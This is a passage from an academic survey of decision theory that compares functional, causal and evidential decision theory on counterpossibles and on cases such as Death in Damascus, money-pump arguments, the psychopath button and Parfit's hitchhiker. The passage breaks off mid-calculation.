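The standard account has a rival because many counterpossibles don't seem to be trivially true. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) takes examples from computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can decide. An algorithm decides a problem if it follows explicit rules and answers every instance correctly in finite time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides the validity problem, which asks whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid. No algorithm decides the halting problem (whether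 a given computer program will eventually stop) or arithmetical truth (whether a given sentence of arithmetic is true) either.

Jenny argues that these limits hold necessarily. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if one does not exist, it could not have existed. Now compare two conditionals:

- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could also decide the halting problem.
- If an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth.

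The conditional about the halting problem is true and the one about arithmetical truth is false. Mathematicians prove this by describing a computer with an "oracle", a component that correctly answers any question about validity. A program can use the oracle to answer every question about halting, but no program can use it to answer every question about arithmetical truth.

On the standard account both conditionals are true. Timothy Williamson, who defends that account, thinks that its theoretical advantages outweigh such judgments and that ordinary speakers are mistaken about counterpossibles. Jenny replies that a whole branch of mathematics depends on distinguishing true counterpossibles from false ones. Textbooks explain that one problem is reducible to another if being able to solve the second would enable us to solve the first. If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem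 would be reducible to every other, and the theory of reducibility would have no subject matter. One could try rephrasing the claims to be about a possible being, such as a god, who knows the answers. Jenny rejects this because it changes what mathematicians take themselves to be doing.

The example strongly suggests that some impossible suppositions have definite consequences, but it gives FDT only limited help. In computability theory, the supposition in effect adds an ability and leaves the rest of mathematics unchanged, and theorems establish exactly what the added ability makes possible. An FDT agent has to replace one output of a function with another, and no comparable body of theorems describes what else would then be different.

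### Ways to build the impossible branch

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek argues that the problem is solvable and describes several philosophical approaches to counterpossibles. Kocurek favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

One approach still evaluates counterfactuals at the most similar worlds, but allows impossible worlds among the candidates. It is hard to say which impossible worlds are similar to ours. For conditionals about computability, Jenny can derive the ordering from the mathematics. For the twins, we would want a world where their function returns "cooperate" and both cooperate to be closer than one where the function returns "cooperate" and only one of them does. We would also want both of these worlds to be closer than MacAskill's world without atoms. These requirements are sensible, but we have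 to impose them on the ordering because they don't follow from the idea of similarity. Kocurek doubts that any one ordering works for every case and suggests tailoring orderings to particular uses. Artificial agents might learn from experience which orderings lead to good results.

FDT's own formulation adds mathematical nodes to causal graphs. Such a graph might have a node for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which it is true. They don't know how to define one, so they reuse Pearl's intervention. This lets the agent change the output of its decision function without drawing the many contradictory conclusions that worried Schwarz, as long as no arrow runs from that output to the rest of arithmetic.

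The drawback is that someone has to decide where the arrows go. Schwarz points to one such decision. Suppose FDT returns one act in a first problem and another in a second. Whoever draws the graph must decide whether supposing a different output in the first problem also changes the output in the second. If it does, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second. A graph with a separate, unconnected node for each input avoids this, but only because whoever drew it left out the arrow.

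Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak treat an impossible supposition as a shift in what the words mean. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates how many such shifts there are. "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" would be true if "1048" named a different number, if the plus sign stood for subtraction, or if we wrote everything to the right of the equals sign in base 16. It would also be true if the plus sign stood for an operation that matches addition except when applied to 6288 and 1048. All of these shifts are possible, and a contradiction arises only if every word keeps its usual meaning.

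On this approach, the agent considers pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the supposition true, and checks whether they also make the consequence true. Kocurek reports that for a simple language of conditionals this produces the same logic as impossible worlds. The approach also suggests how people could know any counterpossibles, since we are used to reasoning about what words might have meant. Kocurek admits that the theory is incomplete, because context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable.

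That gap is large for the twins, because giving "my decision function" a new meaning doesn't make either prisoner cooperate. The agent needs a pair in which the words have a new meaning and both prisoners act differently, and she needs a reason to use it instead of a pair in which only she acts differently. The obvious reason is that both acts depend on the same function, but she was hoping a theory of counterpossibles would supply that dependence.

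### What "my decision function" refers to

Kocurek also argues that an FDT agent usually has no need to suppose anything impossible. Suppose my lottery ticket has the number 7 on it. The number 7 could not have been even, but the number on my ticket could have been, because I might have bought another ticket. "My decision function" is ambiguous in a similar way. On the fixed reading, it refers to the function the agent actually uses, whatever possibility she is considering. On the variable reading, it refers in each possible world to whichever function she uses there. On this second reading, "My decision function returns 'cooperate'" is a contingent claim, true in the worlds where she uses a function that cooperates.

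Yudkowsky and Soares use the fixed reading. Kocurek thinks that the variable reading would give them the verdicts they want, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. It also fits most agents better, because people can't inspect their own decision-making closely enough to know which function they use, and their expected utilities should reflect that uncertainty. Asking what would happen if a particular function had a different output is relevant only to an agent who is certain she uses that function.

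Kocurek states the assumption behind the fixed reading precisely. Let δ be the function that the agent actually uses. The assumption, which Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, is that for any option *a*,

P(my function is δ, supposing my function returns *a*) = P(my function is δ, supposing δ returns *a*) = 1.

In other words, the agent is certain that she would still be using δ even if her function had returned something else. The two readings then yield the same probabilities, given some modest assumptions about supposing, such as that whatever one supposes becomes certain. If she isn't certain that she would still be using δ, the probabilities can differ.

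This assumption is strong. Under it, if δ actually returns "defect", the agent must suppose that δ impossibly returns "cooperate", rather than that she uses some other function that really does return it. This conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Schwarz similarly objects that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which is possible, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why she must hold fixed that she follows FDT.

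Kocurek allows that some agents might satisfy the assumption. A person might learn her decision function through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. A decision theorist might be so convinced by the arguments for a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent might be able to read its own source code, and such agents originally motivated FDT. Those agents would still need a theory of counterpossibles.

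### Asking about a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a proposal they call FDT′, which is much like the variable reading. An FDT′ agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?" rather than "what if my decision function had a different output?" She goes through a set of functions other than her own, works out how well she would do with each, and imitates the best.

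In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has forecast the output of *d*. If she imagines using some function *f* while the forecast still concerns *d*, the forecast no longer tracks her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to keep the two linked, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes the forecasts that would be right if *d* behaved like *f*. She then needs to know what would follow if *d* had a different output, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

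This argument seems too quick. If the agent had used *f* all along, a predictor who studied her would have studied *f*, and the forecast would have matched her choice without any mathematical impossibility. Her function only has to change early enough in the branch for the predictor to notice. If it changes at the last moment, as it would if the closest world were the one whose past best matches ours, the forecast stays the same and she takes both boxes. So the variable reading avoids impossible suppositions, but it needs a rule about how far back the change goes.

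The same is true of twins with a common origin. If someone copied one program into both prisoners, a different original would have given both a different function, so the agent can conclude that she should cooperate. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't want FDT to depend on a common origin. They imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory, much as humans and aliens might both discover arithmetic. If one species had used a different function, the other would presumably have carried on as before. The variable reading then recommends defecting against such a stranger, while the fixed reading recommends cooperating because both are computing the same function. An FDT theorist who wants cooperation in this case therefore can't drop the impossible supposition.

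### Whether the results are still probabilities

For agents who do need impossible suppositions, a further worry is that their probabilities under the supposition may be incoherent. Schwarz argues that when an agent supposes that her function has a different output, she should remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because without them she could hardly calculate anything. But those axioms logically imply that the function does not have that output. She would then be certain of the axioms while rejecting something they imply, which no ordinary probability function allows. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's theorem about expected utility, which assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

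Kocurek illustrates the problem with a bare contradiction. Suppose we image on "A and not A", so that its probability becomes 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and "not A" must each have probability 1. But the probabilities of A and "not A" should add up to 1, so "not A" should also have probability 0.

Kocurek answers that "not" has two meanings here. The laws of probability use the theorist's "not", on which "not A" is true of a scenario exactly when A is false of it. The agent's own "not" may work differently, especially inside an impossible supposition. Intuitionistic logic is a familiar example, since its followers don't accept "A or not A" for every sentence A. A theorist can say that an intuitionist is less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not", while still giving probability 1 to "A or not A" in the theorist's sense.

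An impossible branch can work the same way. The scenarios in the branch have weights that add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the scenarios where it is true. If A and the agent's "not A" are both true in every scenario, each has probability 1. The theorist's "not A" is true in none of them, so it has probability 0, and the theorist's laws of probability still hold.

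This answers the objection that imaging on an impossibility must produce incoherent probabilities, but it leaves open which probabilities the agent should use. In the branch where her function returns "cooperate", she could put all the probability on scenarios in which both twins cooperate, or all of it on scenarios in which only she does. Both assignments obey the laws of probability, but cooperating is worth $1,000,000 under the first and nothing under the second.

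In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski answers the worry about coherence differently, by pointing to logical induction, a method that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted, without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. Demski admits that so far this yields only something like EDT's conditional probabilities, which lead to the same choices as FDT in some problems but not in general. The difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals would seem damning, Demski says, if another approach could avoid it, but Demski suspects that CDT and EDT ultimately face it too.

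### When two systems compute the same function

Everything so far assumes that the twins compute the same function. MacAskill's foreign calculator, which shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, was meant to show that there may be no fact about whether two machines do. A reader replied beneath the essay that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a simple translation turns one's outputs into the other's. The decision problem determines which translation matters. A predictor's simulation that outputs "une boîte" counts as having one-boxed, even if it weighs less than the agent or runs at a different speed.

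The twin dilemma suggests that the sign reversal is less damaging than it looks. Suppose the twin's program always prints the opposite word to the agent's. If the guards translate the twin's words back before recording them, the prisoners' recorded choices are always the same, so the agent should cooperate. If the guards take the words literally, the prisoners' choices are always opposite. The agent then gets nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting, so she should defect. Both answers rely on the fact that the twin's output would change if the agent's did, just as the foreign calculator's display would change if the sum were different. They hold whether we call this one function in two notations or two functions with opposite outputs.

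MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts, a physical system computes a function if some mapping exists from its physical states to the steps of the computation. With enough freedom in choosing the mapping, a great many systems compute a great many functions at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function under some mapping, and supposing that the function has a different output would then mean supposing a different economy too. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence. We can use what the problem requires to decide how to read the twin's output, but that doesn't explain why the economy should stay the same when we suppose a different output.

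Even ordinary copies raise the question of how exact a copy must be. In FDT's formula, the agent intervenes on the output of her function for particular beliefs, goals and observations. If one prisoner's cell is green and the other's is blue, their observations differ, so strictly speaking the graph needs a node for each. *Cheating Death in Damascus* guarantees only that copies of a function give the same output when they have the same input. The agent will want to treat the colour of the walls as irrelevant, and she is surely right to, but nothing in the formula makes it irrelevant.

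Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, and assuming that the opponent's act depends on the agent's function in this way, the two options are worth:

- cooperating: 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $800,000
- defecting: 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000

She should cooperate, as she should at any rate of matching above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The arithmetic is easy once she has a graph in which the opponent's act depends on her function and a random variable. But a procedure that searched the world for exact copies of her would miss this opponent. It might miss even an exact copy if someone had written the program in another language or disguised it.

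The opponent might also match her without containing a copy. *Cheating Death in Damascus* requires the output of a decent but imperfect model of the agent to vary with her own, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that this calls for a theory of similarity between functions that nobody has yet worked out. Suppose someone estimates 6288 + 1048 by adding 6300 and 1000. The estimate, 7300, is close to the true sum, and the method would be about as good for other numbers. But it is unclear whether the theory should imply that 6300 + 1000 would also be different if 6288 + 1048 were, impossibly, 9000.

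An FDT agent's choice should therefore depend on why her opponent's choices match hers 80% of the time. If the opponent runs her decision function and reverses the answer one time in five, she should cooperate. If the opponent follows an unrelated rule that has happened to agree with her in 80% of past cases, her function's output makes no difference to the opponent's choice, and she should defect.

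## Death in Damascus: when every option is expected to be fatal

In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, one option is better for a CDT agent whatever the predictor or the twin has done, so she can decide. With other predictors, she has no such option. Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known example to decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they had an appointment in Aleppo.

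Yudkowsky and Soares turn the story into a decision problem. Death collects each person at the place listed in an appointment book, which is based on perfect predictions of human behaviour. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. If she and Death are in different cities tomorrow, she survives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
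|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

She knows all this, so she knows that she will end up in the top left or bottom right cell and die.

### Why a CDT agent keeps changing her mind

Let *p* be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus. Her act doesn't affect where Death goes, so CDT uses the same *p* in both branches:

- staying: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000
- fleeing: *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

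Suppose she is sure that she will stay. Then Death must be in Damascus, so *p* is 1. Staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999,000, so she decides to flee. But if she is sure that she will flee, Death must be in Aleppo and *p* is 0. Staying is then worth $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so she decides to stay. As Gibbard and Harper put it, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

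This is called decision instability. In Death in Damascus, a change in *p* can reverse CDT's ranking of the options. The instability doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem because CDT ranks two-boxing first at every probability.

Philosophers call an option ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best for an agent who is certain she will take it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but neither staying nor fleeing is. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz asks how both options can be wrong when there are only two.

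Yudkowsky and Soares see four ways for a CDT agent to escape the loop. She could deceive herself about where she is going, keep recalculating until Death arrives, or stop after a while and follow her latest calculation. Or she could find a state of uncertainty that recalculating doesn't disturb. That requires the two options to have the same expected utility:

(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

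This gives *p* = 0.5005. Because Death will be wherever she is, her probability of staying must also be 0.5005. In this equilibrium, CDT values each option at $499,500, although she is certain to die.

### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

James Joyce, building on a model of deliberation that Skyrms published in 1990, argues that a rational agent should reach this equilibrium before she acts. Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. She should not set off for Aleppo yet, because this result is evidence about what she will do. She believes she maximises expected utility, so she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She adjusts her probabilities and recalculates. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she eventually becomes 50.05% confident that she will stay, and settles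 there, if she updates in the right way and never jumps straight to certainty.

The equilibrium determines what she should believe, but it doesn't obviously determine where she should go. Joyce says she may go to either city. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Levinstein and Soares read him as concluding that CDT settles only what the agent should believe at the end of deliberation, not which act is rational.

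The agent could also make a "mixed" decision, leaving her choice to a random process in her head. She would set the probability of staying to 50.05%. At 60%, she would become 60% confident that Death was in Damascus and would prefer to flee. Death can predict this process too, so it doesn't help her survive. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the mixed decisions proposed by Arntzenius and the philosopher David Wallace often depend on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal instead.

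Deliberation can also have more than one possible end. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, a demon has predicted which of three boxes you will take:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the three predictions seem equally likely, red is best. Once you expect to take red, green looks better, and once you expect to take green, the transparent box does. If you are certain you will take the transparent box, all three are worth £100 and you have no reason to switch. But you could also settle on a two-thirds probability of red and a one-third probability of green, in which case CDT values both of those boxes at £110. Both states are equilibria, so a rule that only requires you to deliberate to an equilibrium allows either, and the outcome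 may depend on your initial probabilities.

Some causal theorists see no defect in this. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies Skyrms's model to Death in Damascus and concludes that instability is fascinating but not a difficulty for CDT. The agent's predicament is arguably unstable, because she knows in advance that wherever she goes, the other city will have been safe. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, takes Simon Huttegger's model of deliberation, which brings evidential and causal reasoners to the same choice in Newcomb problems, and extends it to unstable problems.

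These replies answer the complaint that CDT describes the case incoherently. They do less to explain why the agent may spend $1,000 to flee when she is certain she will die in Aleppo. If she randomises at the equilibrium, she flees 49.95% of the time and wastes $499.50 on average.

### Moving Death along with the choice

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, which also changes the entry in Death's book. If the output is "stay", Death is in Damascus and she gets $0; if it is "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she gets −$1,000. She therefore stays. Her calculation is stable because *p* is 1 in the branch for staying and 0 in the branch for fleeing, whatever she expects to do. An EDT agent also stays, since *p* has the same values conditional on each act.

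If Death predicts correctly at the same rate *r* in both cities, staying is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth $1,000 less, so the FDT agent stays however accurate Death is.

If Death looks only at eye colour, an FDT agent treats his location as fixed, as with the predictor who checked only nationality. If Death expects everyone with blue eyes to flee, a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this stays, as a CDT agent would, and both live.

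### A coin that Death cannot predict

So far CDT has cost the agent at most $1,000, but much more is at stake in a variant that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised in 2014. For a small fee, the agent can let a coin toss decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will use the coin but not how it will land, so using it gives her a 50% chance of survival.

Suppose the coin costs $1. It sends her to Aleppo half the time, at a cost of $1,000, so she should expect

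0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499.

Without the coin she is certain to die, so it seems obvious that she should buy it. Yet CDT seems to advise against it, as Schwarz notes in a discussion of Ahmed's paper *Dicing with death*. If she is undecided and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, then by CDT's calculation she already has a 50% chance of surviving, whichever city she picks.

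A CDT agent never buys the coin, whether or not she is undecided. Whatever *p* is, she values the coin at the average of her values for staying and fleeing, minus $1, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. At the equilibrium, she values both staying and fleeing at $499,500, one dollar more than the coin.

CDT's value for the coin is accurate, but its values for staying and fleeing include about a 50% chance of survival that the agent knows she doesn't have. CDT gets this figure by treating her location and Death's as independent, which is true only if she tosses the coin.

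An FDT agent expects $499,499 from buying the coin, $0 from staying and −$1,000 from fleeing, so she buys the coin. An EDT agent does the same. The coin remains worth buying as long as Death would predict correctly more than about 50.05% of the time without it.

A causal theorist can insist that one of the cities is already safe and that the coin doesn't make either of them safer. But a friend who could see Death's book would name whichever city was safe, so the agent can't follow the advice without hearing it, whereas the friend who could see into box B would give the same advice whatever was inside. The coin is better than staying if Death is in Damascus and better than fleeing if Death is in Aleppo, so two-boxers can't use their usual dominance argument to defend refusing the coin.

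Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin. They allow that a version of CDT other than Joyce's or Arntzenius's might recommend taking it.

### When the best act is causally dominated

Levinstein and Soares also describe a case, Death on Olympus, that leaves less room for revising the theory. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where she will be. If he is somewhere else, she becomes immortal, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501.

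| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either of the other options wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules it out, however it treats deliberation, equilibrium or coin flips. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where she dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent compares only the outcomes in which Death has predicted correctly, and climbs the mountain for $500, and an EDT agent also climbs.

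The case shows that no account of deliberation can make CDT and FDT agree here. It is less clear whether it gives a two-boxer a new reason to abandon CDT. Climbing Olympus resembles one-boxing because a predictor makes a dominated act turn out well, and two-boxers already accept that people who take dominated acts can end up richer. Levinstein and Soares think that intuitions about their cases are less divided than intuitions about Newcomb's problem. They may be right, but someone who has carefully considered Newcomb's problem and chosen both boxes has a principled reason to distrust such intuitions.

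### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a case in which the agent could walk away without losing anything. This rules out the excuse, common among two-boxers, that the predictor gave them a bad set of options and they made the best of it.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both of them believe that her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25, so on average he loses $0.25:

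0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A CDT agent buys one anyway. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, but once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

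Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so, following CDT, he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. A series of deals that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

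The seller only needs to predict better than chance for this to work, which weakens any objection from causal theorists that no one could predict them well enough. If her predictions were 55% accurate, she could profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

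An unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, since a box picked by a fair coin would contain money half the time. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box. And if the seller could see him toss the coin and then empty the boxes, CDT would recommend against tossing it. Requiring his choice to be ratifiable doesn't help, because no option is ratifiable without a coin. If he were sure that he would buy nothing, both boxes would probably contain $3 and he would want to buy one.

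A causal theorist might also defend the Monday payment by pointing out that CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem already changes once the predictor has examined the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses her influence over box B when she is examined, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The only change is that on Monday the buyer has to predict Tuesday's purchase, and on Tuesday he chooses it.

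One proposed repair has the buyer follow the policy that CDT would have recommended committing to at the start. This avoids the Monday payment, but he still buys a box if the Tuesday offer is the only one he faces. A more promising repair drops the assumption that he has a single probability for each prediction. He considers several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 probably is, and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

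The same rule works well in Death in Damascus. If the agent's distributions range from near certainty that Death is in Damascus to near certainty that he is in Aleppo, then at worst staying is worth about $0 and fleeing about −$1,000. She therefore stays if there is no coin. If there is one, she buys it, because it is worth $499,499 on every distribution. She won't climb Olympus, since the rule never recommends a dominated act. A causal theorist can therefore avoid several of the embarrassing verdicts and keep the dominance principle, but only by giving up ordinary expected utility.

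### The psychopath button

In the cases with Death and the seller, someone has predicted the agent's choice. The philosopher Andy Egan showed in 2007 that CDT can have a similar problem without a predictor. In his example, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you are quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live with psychopaths than die.

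Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to you if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and that not pressing is worth 0. At first you don't expect to press, and you think there is a 1% chance that you are a psychopath. Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, which is more than 0, so you should press. But if 95% of the people who press are psychopaths, you should expect −85 once you know you are about to press. Egan concludes that CDT recommends a clearly irrational act.

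The deliberational reply is that you shouldn't act on the first calculation, because finding that you are inclined to press is evidence that you are a psychopath, and rational deliberation takes account of that evidence. You become less inclined to press as your probability of being a psychopath rises, and settle when that probability is 10%, where pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. If only 0.5% of those who don't press are psychopaths, you end up about 90% confident that you won't press. Levinstein and Soares accept that this gets the case nearly right, though it may leave a small chance of pressing. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, also thinks the case involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence.

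*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* objects that Egan's verdict relies on a description of the decision that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses, so the case doesn't show that CDT gives the wrong verdict on its own description. The paper grants that CDT still has a problem, because it can recommend an act that looks worse as soon as you decide on it, and it is hard to see how anyone could form a stable intention to perform such an act.

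What FDT recommends about the button depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Your decision function determines those dispositions, so setting its output to "press" makes you a psychopath in that branch, and FDT recommends not pressing. But they acknowledge that psychopathy might instead influence behaviour by bypassing your reasoning. If being a psychopath doesn't depend on your function's output, the probability that you are one stays at 1% in both branches, and with the numbers above FDT would recommend pressing.

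Levinstein and Soares model another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, as follows. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. People without the lesion always hit their target. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At the outset, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −16.7.

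A deliberating CDT agent settles when her probability of having the lesion is 25%, which gives shooting an expected value of 0. With these figures, she then shoots about 32% of the time. Levinstein and Soares say she shoots 25% of the time, but that is right only if the correlation between shooting and the lesion is nearly perfect. In that case she loses 7.5 on average, while people who never shoot lose nothing.

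FDT's answer depends on how the lesion works. A fixed function's output can't depend on whether someone has a lesion, so Levinstein and Soares suppose that everyone has some chance, *y*, of shooting or refraining automatically, and that the lesion affects which automatic response is more likely. Otherwise the agent does what FDT recommends. Among people whose acts FDT determines, 20% still have the lesion, so recommending "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − *y*) on average, and FDT recommends it.

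On this model, the poor results of shooters come from people who shot automatically, so those results give no one else a reason to refrain. But the model doesn't fit the figures in Egan's case, where 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot. If everyone fit the model and FDT recommended shooting, the two rates would add up to at least 100%. An FDT agent can therefore accept Egan's figures only if they describe people who don't decide as she does.

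## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes: choosing after seeing the result

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did. If she could look first, CDT and EDT would both disregard the forecast, since she would have nothing left to infer about it. FDT would still take the forecast into account, so it can recommend leaving $1,000 behind even when she can already see the $1,000,000 in the other box.

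### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver nearby is a stranger. The man has no money with him, so he promises the stranger a large reward for driving him home. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger knows this too and leaves him in the desert for the night.

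Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

The version that decision theorists call Parfit's hitchhiker has higher stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, an agent is dying in the desert, and she counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent who reaches the city won't pay, because nothing she does there can put her back in the desert. An EDT agent won't pay either, because once she knows she is safe, learning that she had paid would only mean that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them to die. An FDT agent would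 pay, so she can promise honestly, and the driver almost always rescues her.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, from Gary Drescher's 2006 book, the agent can see into both boxes. Box A contains $1,000 as before. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecast that she would leave box A on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and FDT recommends taking only box B.

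Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that anyone facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these are the same problem. In each, the agent gains $1,000,000 if and only if someone predicts that she will give up $1,000 once the gain is visible. The payoffs bear this out, if being left in the desert counts as zero:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
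| She has the gain and gives up $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She has the gain and keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She does not have the gain | $0 | $1,000 |

The last figure for the boxes assumes that she takes both boxes when box B is empty. Every figure for the boxes is $1,000 higher than the corresponding figure for the hitchhiker, but this doesn't change how an expected utility maximiser ranks her options.

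Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because the money is vivid in one and death in the other, or because a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that these intuitions deserve little trust. But defenders of CDT can also use the moral explanation. A CDT agent who would mind cheating her rescuer more than losing $1,000 will pay, and so will usually survive, much as a CDT agent who cares about her twin will cooperate. That could explain why paying seems right in the desert without giving anyone a reason to leave money in a box.

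The reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces. With the payoffs above, an agent who would pay does better on average than one who wouldn't if the driver reads both kinds of people correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. A causal theorist might say that an ideal agent would control her expression. Yudkowsky replies that real people often can't, so what they would do in the city affects what the driver sees in the desert.

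### The observation as an input

A CDT or EDT agent conditions on box B being full before she compares her options. The box is then full with probability 1 whatever she does, so she expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one. An EDT agent who sees a full box and then finds herself taking both infers, as Yudkowsky notes, that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, not that the box is empty.

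In FDT, the agent's decision function can return different choices for the inputs "full" and "empty", so her graph has a separate node for each output. The forecast depends on the output for "full", and it determines what she sees and therefore which output controls her act. When she sees a full box, she sets the output for "full" and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the contents of the box. She uses the observation to choose which node to set, but she doesn't hold the observation fixed when she works out what would follow.

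Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and let *q* be her probability of taking both boxes if she sees that box B is empty. Her two branches are worth:

- one-boxing on "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
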